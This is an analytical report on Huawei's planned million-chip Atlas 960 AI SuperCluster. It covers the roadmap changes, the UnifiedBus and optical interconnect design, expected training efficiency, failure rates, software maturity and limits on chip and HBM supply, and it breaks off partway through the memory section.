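# Huawei's planned million-chip Atlas 960 SuperCluster

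## What has Huawei promised, and where does the plan stand?

The Atlas 960 SuperCluster is an AI computing system that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, announced in September 2025 for release in the fourth quarter of 2027. It would connect more than one million Ascend 960 chips to reach a peak of 2 ZFLOPS, or 2 × 10^21 arithmetic operations a second, in the FP8 number format, and twice that in the shorter FP4 format. As of early December 2026, the system is still a plan. Huawei expects the first Ascend 960 chips to be ready in early 2027. It has announced a much smaller building block than it first described, and it has not publicly named a buyer or a site for a million-chip cluster.

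An Ascend chip is an AI accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Huawei also calls it an NPU (neural processing unit) or a card. Engineers rate these chips by peak operations per second, where one PFLOPS is 10^15, one EFLOPS is 10^18 and one ZFLOPS is 10^21. A rating means little without its number format. FP8 and FP4 store each number in 8 and 4 bits, and using fewer bits allows more operations per second but lowers precision. A real training run uses only part of the peak, a share that engineers call model FLOPs utilization (MFU). The chip also needs a steady supply of data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips packaged beside the processor.

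Huawei groups its chips at two levels. A SuperPoD consists of many cabinets of Ascend chips, linked so tightly that software can treat them as one machine. Huawei (2025) described it in its launch release as "a single logical machine, made up of multiple physical machines". A SuperCluster joins many SuperPoDs through a network. UnifiedBus, Huawei's own protocol for connecting chips, memory and storage, carries the traffic inside a SuperPoD and can also link one SuperPoD to another.

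### Why Huawei relies on so many chips

The plan starts from a weakness in manufacturing. Western export controls restrict Huawei's access to the newest process nodes, or generations of chip manufacturing. Each newer node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy per operation. Eric Xu, one of the executives who take turns as Huawei's chairman, described the consequences in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), his speech at the company's annual conference in Shanghai.

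He opened with five points that he had first made a year earlier. First, progress in AI depends on a sustainable supply of computing power. Second, the Chinese mainland will lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time". Third, a sustainable supply therefore has to come from the nodes that are practically available. Fourth, AI has become the main source of demand for computing power, and this is changing the structure of computing systems. Fifth, Huawei's strategy is to build a new architecture out of SuperPoDs and SuperClusters. Later in the speech, he said more bluntly that Huawei has no access to advanced nodes, so it looks for breakthroughs in connecting more chips.

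Huawei uses more chips to make up for each one being weaker. According to Xu, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the generation before the 960, has 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's planned NVL144 system but only 6.7 times the computing power. By those figures, each Nvidia processor is worth about eight and a half Ascend 950 chips. Using more chips also takes more cabling, floor space and electricity. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Xu calls this approach the "group army".

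### The targets of September 2025

Under Xu's roadmap, Huawei would release a new Ascend generation every year and double computing power each time. The Ascend 950 was to deliver 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4. The Ascend 960, due in the fourth quarter of 2027, was to double both figures, along with memory capacity and bandwidth. An Ascend 970 would follow a year later and double computing power again.

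The Atlas 960 SuperPoD was to hold up to 15,488 Ascend 960 chips in 220 cabinets, 176 for computing and 44 for communications, on 2,200 square metres of floor. Xu said it would deliver 30 EFLOPS in FP8 and 60 EFLOPS in FP4, with 4,460 TB of memory. At 2 PFLOPS per chip in FP8, the total is 30.98 EFLOPS, which Huawei evidently rounded down. The memory works out to 288 GB per chip, twice the 144 GB of the Ascend 950DT. Xu also said the SuperPoD would have twice the computing power of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, but 30 EFLOPS is nearly four times the older system's 8, because each chip is twice as fast and there are almost twice as many.

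The sums for the SuperCluster are just as simple:

- 1,000,000 chips × 2 PFLOPS = 2,000,000 PFLOPS = 2 ZFLOPS in FP8
- 1,000,000 chips × 4 PFLOPS = 4,000,000 PFLOPS = 4 ZFLOPS in FP4

Xu did not give the number of SuperPoDs. Sixty-four, the number he gave for the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, would hold 991,232 chips, just short of one million. Sixty-five would hold 1,006,720 chips and fill 14,300 cabinets and 143,000 square metres, about twenty football pitches, not counting the network between them.

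The headline figure is therefore the result of a multiplication. Nobody could have measured it, because the chip was still in development. Xu said that Huawei would take the SuperCluster to market in the fourth quarter of 2027, at the same time as the Atlas 960 SuperPoD. That is a commitment to offer a product, and Huawei could keep it before any customer had switched on a million chips. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* restates the target less precisely, as one zettaFLOP, half of Huawei's FP8 figure, from "almost a million" chips.

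### What changed in September 2026

David Wang (Wang Tao in Chinese), another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave the keynote at the next conference on 17 September 2026. Development of the Ascend 960 had gone faster than expected, according to Huawei's Chinese summary of the speech, published the same day (杨, 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). The chip now comes in two versions. The 960DT should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter ahead. In the 950 series, Huawei uses DT for the version meant for training models and generating their output, and PR for the version meant for reading prompts and for recommendation systems. If the 960 series keeps that division, a training cluster would need the 960DT, the version furthest ahead of plan.

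Huawei has also kept or raised the chips' planned specifications. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, reported from the hall for the technology outlet Zhidx that the 960DT keeps its 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 4 PFLOPS in FP4. It carries up to 288 GB of HBM with 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth, above the 8 TB/s that the 2025 roadmap implied. For the 960PR, Wang announced 8 PFLOPS in FP4, twice the original target for the series. These are design figures, as Huawei has not yet released the chips.

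The SuperPoD went the other way. Wang launched a version with 4,096 chips, about a quarter of the number Xu had given.

| | Huawei's target, September 2025 | Huawei's announcement, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960 chip | Q4 2027 | 960DT in Q1 2027, 960PR in Q3 2027 |
| Peak per chip, FP8 | 2 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS (960DT) |
| Chips per SuperPoD | up to 15,488 | up to 4,096 |
| Peak per SuperPoD, FP8 | 30 EFLOPS | 8 EFLOPS |
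| Memory per SuperPoD | 4,460 TB | 1 PB of HBM |
| SuperPoD on the market | Q4 2027 | Q2 to Q4 2027 (reports differ) |
| Chips per SuperCluster | more than 1 million | up to 512,000, or up to 1 million with a further network topology |
| Peak per SuperCluster | 2 ZFLOPS in FP8, 4 ZFLOPS in FP4 | no figure |
| SuperCluster on the market | Q4 2027 | no date |

The new SuperPoD is planned to deliver eight EFLOPS in FP8 and 16 in FP4, with roughly a petabyte of memory. Xu promised the same figures in 2025 for a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD at the end of 2026. Huawei now plans to reach that level in 2027 with half as many chips, each twice as fast. The chips are therefore ahead of the roadmap, but the largest machine that behaves as one computer is at least two quarters late, unless a full-size Atlas 950 SuperPoD appears in the meantime.

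Reporters disagree about when the 4,096-chip system goes on sale. 李 and 王 (2026), in *华为昇腾超节点已部署1000多套 下一代昇腾960提前亮相*, report that an air-cooled version will go on sale in the second quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one in the third. 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, relies on another newspaper and puts each version a quarter later. The business outlet Yicai also gave the third quarter for the liquid-cooled version, so that date has more support. On either schedule, the SuperPoD arrives no later than Xu's original date.

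Huawei has not said that it has dropped the 15,488-chip design. Its English release on the keynote (Huawei, 2026) called the 4,096-chip system the "Atlas 960E", a name that could distinguish it from a larger Atlas 960, but did not mention the older design. Chinese coverage does not make this distinction. 凤凰网科技's *华为副董事长汪涛：发布全球首个NPO技术超节点昇腾960* (2026) describes the same liquid-cooled machine, with the same 5,500 optical engines connecting its chips, but calls it the Ascend 960 SuperPoD. 李 gives 4,096 chips as the maximum for that SuperPoD. The smaller system has most likely replaced the larger one for 2027, but this is an inference from Huawei's silence.

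Some of the press missed the change. In *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD*, published on the day of the keynote, Jin (2026) reported that Huawei had presented a system of 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets on 2,200 square metres, which are Xu's numbers from the year before. Later in the same article, Jin writes that Huawei's new interconnect joins up to 4,000 processors in one SuperPoD. Where other coverage from late 2026 gives the 15,488 figure, it may well come from the 2025 speech.

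Huawei could still build a million-chip cluster from smaller SuperPoDs, but it would need 245 SuperPoDs of 4,096 chips to pass one million, instead of 65 of the original size. More of the traffic would then have to cross the network between SuperPoDs instead of staying on the tight links inside one.

Huawei stated in the release that its network can connect up to 512,000 chips, or up to one million with an additional topology. But neither the release nor the Chinese summary gives a launch date for a SuperCluster or a total in ZFLOPS, and Huawei does not appear to have repeated either figure since September 2025. The missing date matters more than the missing total, because a million chips at 2 PFLOPS each still make 2 ZFLOPS. *华为昇腾960超节点落地 AI算力竞争从单芯片转向系统工程* (林, 2026), an analysis from the day of the keynote, classed the million-chip cluster as a planning target. Two months later, Live Science's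 *Huawei unveils 'SuperCluster' architecture designed to make 1 million AI chips work* still described it as something that Huawei's engineers say their architecture can do "one day".

### How Huawei delivered the earlier systems

Huawei has a good record with small SuperPoDs. It launched the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, with up to 384 Ascend 910C chips and 300 PFLOPS, in March 2025. By that September, Xu counted more than 300 of them at over 20 customers. A year later the number had passed 1,000, according to the summary that 杨 published, and 王 reported more than 370 customers for Huawei's Ascend SuperPoDs. (董 credits the thousand systems to the newer Ascend 950, which seems to be a slip, since Huawei's summary ties them to the 910C.)

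A thousand full systems would hold 384,000 chips, so Huawei has shipped hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips. But they are spread across many customers, who have on average fewer than three SuperPoDs each, or about a thousand chips. Some customers must own far more, and Huawei can link SuperPoDs into clusters, but the delivery count is not evidence that anyone has run several hundred thousand Ascend chips as one system.

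The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is the better test, because Huawei announced it in the same speech as the Atlas 960 and in the same terms. Xu said it would have up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, deliver 8 EFLOPS in FP8, and arrive in the fourth quarter of 2026. The specification had not changed when Huawei took the system to the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March 2026. TelecomLead's *Huawei Unveils Atlas 950 and TaiShan 950 SuperPoD at MWC Barcelona 2026* still lists up to 8,192 chips.

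In July, Huawei showed the system at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (Li, 2026) had described this in advance as its first public showing. *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (Jin, 2026) reported that the machine on display had 1,024 chips. Its peak performance was 1 EFLOPS in FP8, an eighth of the specification.

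By September, Huawei was describing the Ascend 950 SuperPoD as in commercial use at scale, a quarter earlier than Xu had promised, but the systems whose sizes are public are small. Huawei's cloud division announced a commercial service on Ascend 950 systems, to start in China on 30 September and in other markets on 30 November. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives the size of each cluster as 1,024 chips. The system that Huawei prepared for an industry conference in Jinan in October also had 1,024 chips, in 16 compute cabinets, according to ChinaTechNews. The full design has 128 compute cabinets, so this system is one eighth of the size, apparently with the same 64 chips per cabinet.

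Whether the full version is still coming is unclear. In October, ChinaTechNews was still describing an architecture for up to 8,192 chips. But *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported that the maximum had risen from 1,024 chips in the previous generation to 4,096 in the new one. Yicai's report on the keynote, *华为发布业内首个基于NPO的超节点昇腾960超节点，明年三季度上市* (李, 2026), called the 4,096-chip system the largest SuperPoD in the industry. Neither description makes sense if customers were already receiving SuperPoDs twice that size.

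By early December 2026, there was no public record of Huawei delivering a full 8,192-chip system or the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which Xu had announced for the same quarter. The SuperCluster was to combine 64 full SuperPoDs, with more than 520,000 chips in over 10,000 cabinets, and provide 524 EFLOPS in FP8. The absence of news counts against the Atlas 960 plan, because building the Atlas 950 SuperCluster would test Huawei's ability to build a system twice its size. It is weaker evidence than a cancellation would be, since the quarter had a few weeks left and large installations in China are not always announced. Assembling the Atlas 950 SuperCluster from the 1,024-chip machines that Huawei has shown would take 512 of them.

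Demand is as uncertain as delivery. In 杨's text of the keynote, Wang described clusters of 100,000 chips as standard equipment for training the most advanced models, which have around ten trillion parameters. Twenty-five of the new SuperPoDs would supply that many chips. A buyer of the full SuperCluster would have to want ten times as many in a single system, and there are few candidates. Live Science quotes a forecast of roughly six or seven frontier AI laboratories in China over the next two years, and none of them has publicly ordered the full SuperCluster.

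## How would a million chips work together?

A million Ascend chips would do much less than a million times the work of one, because during training they must keep stopping to exchange results. A model with trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, is too large for one chip, so engineers split the model and its training data across the cluster. In every step, each chip computes its share, sends its results to the chips that need them, and waits for the others to finish.

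Liao (2026), in *Many Processors, Still One Computer*, describes the cost with a standard model of parallel computing. Liao is chief scientist at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary. In this model:

time per step = slowest chip's computation + (data exchanged ÷ network throughput) + time to synchronize

Adding chips shrinks each chip's share of the computation, but the other two terms shrink less or grow. The slowest chip also delays the others more often as the cluster grows. If each chip had a one-in-a-million chance of running late in any step, a server with eight chips would finish almost every step on time. In a cluster of a million, at least one chip would be late in 63% of steps, and the rest would have to wait for it.

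In a product release from its 2025 conference, Huawei (2025) claimed that its architecture lets usable computing power grow linearly with cluster size. On the same day, however, Xu projected that the original Atlas 960 SuperPoD would have 3.8 times the peak computing power of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD but train only 3.2 times as fast, processing 15.9 million tokens (fragments of text) per second, compared with 4.91 million. One likely reason is that each chip's arithmetic rate doubles while its interconnect bandwidth, by Xu's totals, rises only from about 2.0 to 2.2 TB/s.

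### Which traffic needs the tight links

Engineers split a model in several ways at once, and each way produces a different amount of traffic. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Huawei's network design, analysed an in-house mixture-of-experts model with two trillion parameters. This type of model sends each token to a few of its many specialised sub-networks, or experts. The last column follows Liao's later paper.

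| Method | What the chips divide | Share of traffic | Links it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | each matrix operation | 52.9% | the fastest, within a small group |
| Sequence parallelism | each text sequence | 44.1% | high bandwidth between neighbours |
| Expert parallelism | the experts | 1.5% | high total bandwidth across a group |
| Pipeline parallelism | the model's layers | 0.1% | can cross cabinets |
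| Data parallelism | the training data | 1.3% | can cross data halls |

Tensor parallelism, which produces the heaviest traffic, usually involves 8 to 64 neighbouring chips, so it fits easily inside a SuperPoD of 4,096 chips. Huawei's move to a smaller SuperPoD therefore hurts performance less than the drop in chip count suggests. The network between SuperPoDs can be slower if software keeps each of these groups within one SuperPoD.

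Chips can spend a long time waiting even when they exchange little data. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how the AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on CloudMatrix384, the cloud version of Huawei's 384-chip SuperPoD. Before the team optimised the run, communication took 52.2% of the chips' measured working time. Pipeline transfers made up 36.7% of that communication time, largely because chips were waiting for an earlier stage to finish. Faster cables do little to shorten these waits, which come from uneven work.

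### Links inside a SuperPoD

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes two separate networks in CloudMatrix384. The UnifiedBus network connects all 384 chips, and a slower one connects them to other SuperPoDs. Inside the SuperPoD, moving data between eight-chip nodes reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

Bandwidth falls more sharply outside the cabinet in Nvidia's systems than in Huawei's. According to China Economic Net's summary of a press session on 17 September 2026, Xu said that bandwidth in Nvidia's 72-chip system falls from 1.8 TB/s inside the cabinet to 0.2 TB/s outside it, while Huawei's UnifiedBus carries up to 0.8 TB/s between cabinets. The research group Epoch AI, in a 2026 assessment of Huawei's chips, also finds a ninefold drop outside Nvidia's cabinet.

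But Epoch AI disputes that Huawei's larger SuperPoDs offer the same uniform bandwidth as CloudMatrix384. In the Atlas 950 design, 64 chips form a rack, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. The advertised 1 TB/s per chip in each direction is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Two distant chips may get less, because they share links with other chips' traffic. Huawei advertises 8,192 chips connected "without convergence", meaning that bandwidth does not narrow at higher layers. Yet Liao and colleagues present narrowing as a strength of their design, since it saves money where traffic is light. Huawei could settle the matter by publishing the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other half, but Epoch AI found no such figure.

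The 1,024-chip systems Huawei has shown in public are each the size of one pod. They contain none of the switches that connect pods, so they do not test the part of the design that Epoch AI questions.

### How UnifiedBus works

UnifiedBus gives memory throughout the SuperPoD a common set of addresses, so a processor can access remote data with a "load" or "store" instruction, much as it would for its own memory. In an ordinary network, the processor sends a message, and software at both ends handles the request and the reply. With UnifiedBus, any chip can start a transfer without going through a host processor.

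*OpenURMA* (2026), an independent implementation of the protocol, identifies the processing stages that add delay to a request. An ordinary request passes through ten stages, but a load or store passes through only five because it skips the transport layer, which numbers packets and resends lost ones. It can skip this layer because the processor already tracks which data it is waiting for. The shortcut works only for simple loads and stores. The project's latency results come from simulation.

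The second element is a single protocol that runs from the chip package to the far end of the cluster. At the press session, Liao estimated that switching between Nvidia's two protocols, NVLink inside the rack and InfiniBand outside, takes microseconds or longer. With UnifiedBus, a packet can pass from the inner network to the outer one in about 150 nanoseconds because it doesn't need translating between protocols.

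Copper cables can join at most two cabinets, while optical links reach further but fail more often. Xu said that Huawei's optical paths detect a fault and switch to a backup within about 100 nanoseconds, too fast for the training software to detect. He said the links reach more than 200 metres and the delay between chips in different cabinets is 2.1 microseconds, down from about 3 with existing technology.

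Liao's paper gives a much lower figure, around 100 nanoseconds for a round trip. Both figures can be right only if they are for different distances. Light travels about 200 metres through glass fibre in a microsecond, so a 100-nanosecond round trip can cover at most ten metres each way, even with no switches along the route. All these performance figures are Huawei's own.

### The network between SuperPoDs

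Customers can choose between two protocols for connecting SuperPoDs to each other. The more common one, RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), lets one machine read or write another's memory across an Ethernet network without involving the other machine's main processor. UnifiedBus over Ethernet (UBoE) carries Huawei's own protocol across the same kind of network, so customers can keep their existing Ethernet switches.

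Xu recommends UBoE because it has lower static latency and higher reliability, and needs fewer switches and optical modules. Static latency is the delay when the network is idle, so a lower figure is little evidence of how well UBoE handles congestion, which matters more when a million chips exchange results at once. An argument for RoCE is that existing software already supports it, which is why CloudMatrix384 uses it between SuperPoDs.

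In its 2026 design, Huawei arranges the switches in a two-layer Clos network. Chips connect to a lower layer of switches, and each lower switch connects to every switch in the upper layer. Data passes through at most three switches between any two chips, with many routes available. If each switch has P ports and the lower ones use half of them for chips, the network can connect P × P/2 chips.

李 gives the limit as 32,000 chips for a network with one plane and 512,000 for one with several. 杨 specifies four planes. It may seem odd that four planes reach sixteen times as many chips, but the formula offers an explanation:

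- One plane, 256 ports per switch: 256 × 128 = 32,768 chips
- Four planes, 1,024 ports per switch: 1,024 × 512 = 524,288 chips

Each chip splits its outgoing bandwidth among four slower links, one to each plane. A switch of the same total capacity can then serve four times as many links, and the number of chips the network can connect grows with the square of the number of links per switch. The port counts here are reconstructed from Huawei's totals.

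Huawei adds a "multi-rail" topology to reach one million chips, but gives no details. In the usual form of this design, chips in the same position in each SuperPoD share a network, called a rail. To send data to another rail, a chip first passes it to a neighbour inside its own SuperPoD. Two rails of 512,000 chips each would be enough for a million chips, but would add traffic to the links inside each SuperPoD.

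These are limits on what the network could connect, and the largest system Huawei reports building is much smaller. In a release of 17 September, *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026), Huawei named the overall design Peerium and announced that an Atlas 950 SuperCluster with 256,000 chips was "already being deployed". It also said it was testing the Atlas 960 system.

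A working cluster of that size would be the best available evidence for the larger plan, though it would have half the chips Xu promised for the Atlas 950 SuperCluster. It was probably far from complete in September. According to Media OutReach Newswire's summary of the press session, Xu said SuperPoDs with the 950DT, the training chip, were still being tested and large-scale supply would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Huawei has published no training results from the cluster.

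### How Hi-ONE works

Optical links need a device that turns electrical signals into light. In a conventional system, this device is a pluggable module at the edge of the equipment, and the signal has to cross a long stretch of copper to reach it. Copper weakens the signal badly at high data rates. Liao puts the loss on a fully electrical path at more than 20 decibels, which leaves less than a hundredth of the signal's power.

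Near-packaged optics shorten the copper connection between a chip and its optical parts. Xu said that Huawei's Hi-ONE engine sits about five centimetres from the main chip and contains its own light source. According to Liao, the near-packaged design removes 9 to 11 decibels of loss. Co-packaged optics, which put the optical parts inside the chip package, would remove only about three decibels more. Liao prefers the near-packaged design because engineers can test and replace each engine separately, and because it costs over 40% less.

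Each Hi-ONE carries 7.2 Tb/s. According to 杨, a 4,096-chip SuperPoD uses 5,500 of them in place of 48,000 modules of 800 Gb/s. Some coverage gives 40,000 modules, but the capacities support the higher number:

- 5,500 × 7.2 Tb/s = 39,600 Tb/s
- 48,000 × 0.8 Tb/s = 38,400 Tb/s
- 40,000 × 0.8 Tb/s = 32,000 Tb/s

The change also saves power and leaves fewer parts to fail.

### How much of the peak would be usable?

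Huawei gave two different figures for the gain in MFU at its 2026 conference. According to 杨, Huawei's Markov laboratory simulated two clusters of 100,000 chips, one made of 4,096-chip SuperPoDs and the other of eight-chip servers, and found that the SuperPoDs raised MFU 2.75-fold. 李 reports that Yang Chaobin, who heads Huawei's ICT business, separately claimed that UnifiedBus lifts MFU in a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35%, a 1.75-fold gain. Yang's claim comes without a description of the starting system or any indication of whether Huawei measured or simulated the result.

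The smaller gain fits better with Huawei's other numbers. 杨 also reports that communication takes more than 40% of training time in clusters of traditional servers. If it takes 43%, removing all of it would speed up training 1.75-fold. For faster communication alone to produce a 2.75-fold gain, communication would have to take at least 64% of training time. The two claims may describe different models or baselines. Someone may also have changed a rise to 1.75 times into a rise *by* 1.75 times, which would give exactly 2.75. Huawei has not explained the difference.

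At 35% MFU, the planned SuperCluster's 2 ZFLOPS in FP8 would yield 0.7 ZFLOPS. A training run of 10^27 operations would then take:

10^27 ÷ (0.7 × 10^21 per second) ≈ 1.43 million seconds ≈ 17 days

At 20%, it would take 29 days. Both times are probably too short, because Yang gave his percentages for 100,000 chips, and a cluster ten times larger would likely waste more.

The measured results come from much smaller systems. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30.0% MFU for a Huawei model trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips, fewer than 1% of the planned million. The *SLAI T-Rex* team reached 34.22% on CloudMatrix384 after extensive tuning, up from 11.67% with its original open-source recipe. So 35% is believable for a well-tuned run on thousands of chips, and Huawei claims UnifiedBus can maintain that figure across 100,000 chips.

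In their design study, Liao and colleagues report at least 95% linearity, meaning that performance per chip hardly falls as the system grows. They also found that their network performed within 7% of a full Clos network while using 98% fewer of the largest switches. But the system they describe has at most about 8,000 chips. The CloudMatrix384 paper reports measurements of inference, the running of a finished model. DeepSeek-R1 generated text at 1,943 tokens per second per chip. This is good evidence for the links inside one SuperPoD but little evidence about a million chips, since an operator can serve more users by running separate copies of a model.

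MFU figures from different teams are also hard to compare. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a study of training on the Atlas 900 A3, counts only the experts that a token uses and only the half of the attention calculation that the model needs. A team that counted everything would report a higher MFU at the same speed. MFU also depends on the number format. The Ascend 910C has no FP8 mode, so its training MFU is presumably calculated against a slower 16-bit peak. An Ascend 960 running in FP8 would finish its arithmetic sooner and spend a larger share of its time waiting for data, unless communication sped up as much.

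### Failures

If the parts of a machine fail independently, the average time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of parts. Liao and colleagues give the example of a cluster with 100,000 chips whose links each last five years on average. With one such link per chip, a link fails about every 26 minutes. With a million chips, the interval is under three minutes.

Hi-ONE helps by reducing the number of optical parts. A million chips in 245 SuperPoDs would need about 11.8 million conventional modules, and if each lasted five years, one would fail every 13 seconds. With Hi-ONE, they would need about 1.35 million engines, and if those lasted as long, one would fail every two minutes. Huawei expects Hi-ONE to double the time that a SuperPoD runs without a fault. That improvement is much smaller than the ninefold cut in optical parts, presumably because chips, power supplies and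 cooling also fail.

Most of these faults need not stop a training run. Fast switching can route around a broken link, and the UB-Mesh design adds one spare chip to every 64 to take over when one fails. Operators also save the model's state regularly. If a fault does stop the run, they restart from the last copy and lose the work done since.

Huawei says a 4,096-chip SuperPoD is available 99.8% of the time, which allows about 17 hours of downtime a year. If 245 SuperPoDs failed independently at that rate, all of them would be working at once only 61% of the time. A million-chip run would therefore need spare SuperPoDs, or software that can continue when one fails.

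### The state of CANN

CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers rely on. It includes the compiler and the library of kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a chip. Huawei has moved CANN to open-source development. 杨 reports that it has 5,200 active developers a month, that 61% of all contributors come from outside Huawei, and that more than 40 models have been trained on Ascend from the start. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, now offers Ascend support from its official website.

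Outside users describe a less mature product. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of two Ascend deployments, found that moving a demanding workload from CUDA was "far from a recompile". The team traced many failures to the chip, the compiler, the kernel library and Huawei's plug-in for running models. Epoch AI judges that CANN is years behind CUDA. It also reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia.

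The *SLAI T-Rex* measurements show how much immature kernels can slow training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to each other. One kernel for this took 17% of computing time, while the units meant to do its arithmetic were busy less than 10% of the time. The team built an AI agent to rewrite such kernels, merged many small operations, and changed how it split the model across chips. Together these changes made training 2.93 times as efficient on the same hardware, a larger gain than Huawei claims for its interconnect.

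A buyer of the SuperCluster would have to repeat much of that work for each new model design. At the 11.67% the team started at, the 17-day run on a million chips would take about 50 days.

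## Can enough chips and memory be made?

Huawei could probably get enough processor dies for a million Ascend 960 chips, but Chinese factories are unlikely to make enough HBM for them by the end of 2027. The SuperCluster would also compete for chips with hundreds of other customers, and Huawei already cannot meet demand in China.

### From wafer to finished chip

Making an Ascend chip takes three steps. A foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, prints circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts them into processor dies. Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading foundry, for this step. A memory maker stacks thin memory dies to form HBM. A packaging company then mounts the processor dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a base with dense wiring that carries data between them.

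US export controls restrict the first two steps much more than the third.

| Step | Main Chinese companies | What the controls restrict | What China can still buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | SMIC | Huawei's use of foreign foundries; the most advanced lithography machines | older machines that can make 7 nm-class chips |
| HBM | CXMT, XMC | advanced foreign HBM, since December 2024; some tools for making the vertical connections in a stack | some equivalent tools from Japan |
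| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | little | most tools for aligning and bonding dies |

SMIC lacks the newest lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto wafers, so it has to build up fine patterns through repeated exposures. This is slower, costs more and leaves more room for error. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at roughly the 5 nm level until at least the end of the decade. It also expects the Ascend 960 to use the same SMIC process as the 950. Huawei would then have to double the chip's performance mainly by putting more silicon into each package.

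Huawei's past output is a poor guide to what SMIC can do, because TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, made much of the silicon. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, write that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected those dies to run out within nine months. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview on Huawei's prospects against Nvidia, one speaker says nobody knows how many Ascend dies SMIC has made.

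### How many dies could SMIC supply?

A simple formula gives the number of chips:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per package

Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects fall at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and yield drops exponentially as die area grows. In Epoch AI's example, if SMIC makes a 137 mm² phone chip at a 70% yield, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. By the same calculation, about 35% of 400 mm² dies would work.

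Huawei probably shrank its dies to get more working chips from each wafer. The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 950 has two of about 400 mm². At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, one wafer would yield enough working dies for about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs.

For 2026, the inputs are:

- **Wafers:** 20,000 a month, or 240,000 a year. Patel and colleagues put the most that Ascend production would need at this level. It is a third of the 60,000 a month they projected for SMIC's advanced lines in 2026.
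- **Dies per wafer:** 143, from the usual geometric estimate for 400 mm² dies on a 300 mm wafer.
- **Yield:** 35%, as above.
- **Dies per package:** two, as in the Ascend 950.

240,000 × 143 × 0.35 ÷ 2 ≈ 6.0 million chips

Packaging losses would reduce the total to 4.8 million chips if 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes. That is more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, so something other than SMIC's capacity is probably limiting production. The die yield is the least certain input, since it comes from an illustration rather than SMIC's records. But even at a 10% die yield, the same wafers would supply about 1.4 million chips.

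A million Ascend 960s would need more silicon per chip, and Huawei has not published the layout. Two possibilities, with the same defect density and packaging losses, show how much the layout matters:

- Four 400 mm² dies per chip: about 100,000 wafers
- Two 800 mm² dies per chip: about 320,000 wafers

Patel and colleagues projected that SMIC would have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, or 960,000 over the year. One SuperCluster would therefore take between a tenth and a third of SMIC's advanced capacity. Huawei is also equipping its own factories, which could add to the supply.

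Whether SMIC has spare capacity is disputed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) suggested that Chinese foundries may be struggling to make high-performing AI chips for Huawei at scale.

Production time is also a problem. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. To have a million chips ready by the start of the fourth quarter of 2027, SMIC would have to start the last wafers by about the end of January. Any capacity it adds after that would come too late.

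### The memory for one SuperCluster

A million Ascend 960s, with up to 288 GB of HBM each, would need up to 288 PB in total. That is 8 million 36 GB stacks or 12 million 24 GB stacks.

Even the foreign memory stockpile that supplied Huawei through 2025 would have been too small for a million-chip cluster. Patel and colleagues count 13 million foreign stacks that reached China, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped seven million in the month between when the US announced its controls in December 2024 and when it began enforcing them. At Epoch AI's figure of 16 GB per stack, the stockpile held 208 PB, enough for about 720,000 Ascend 960s.

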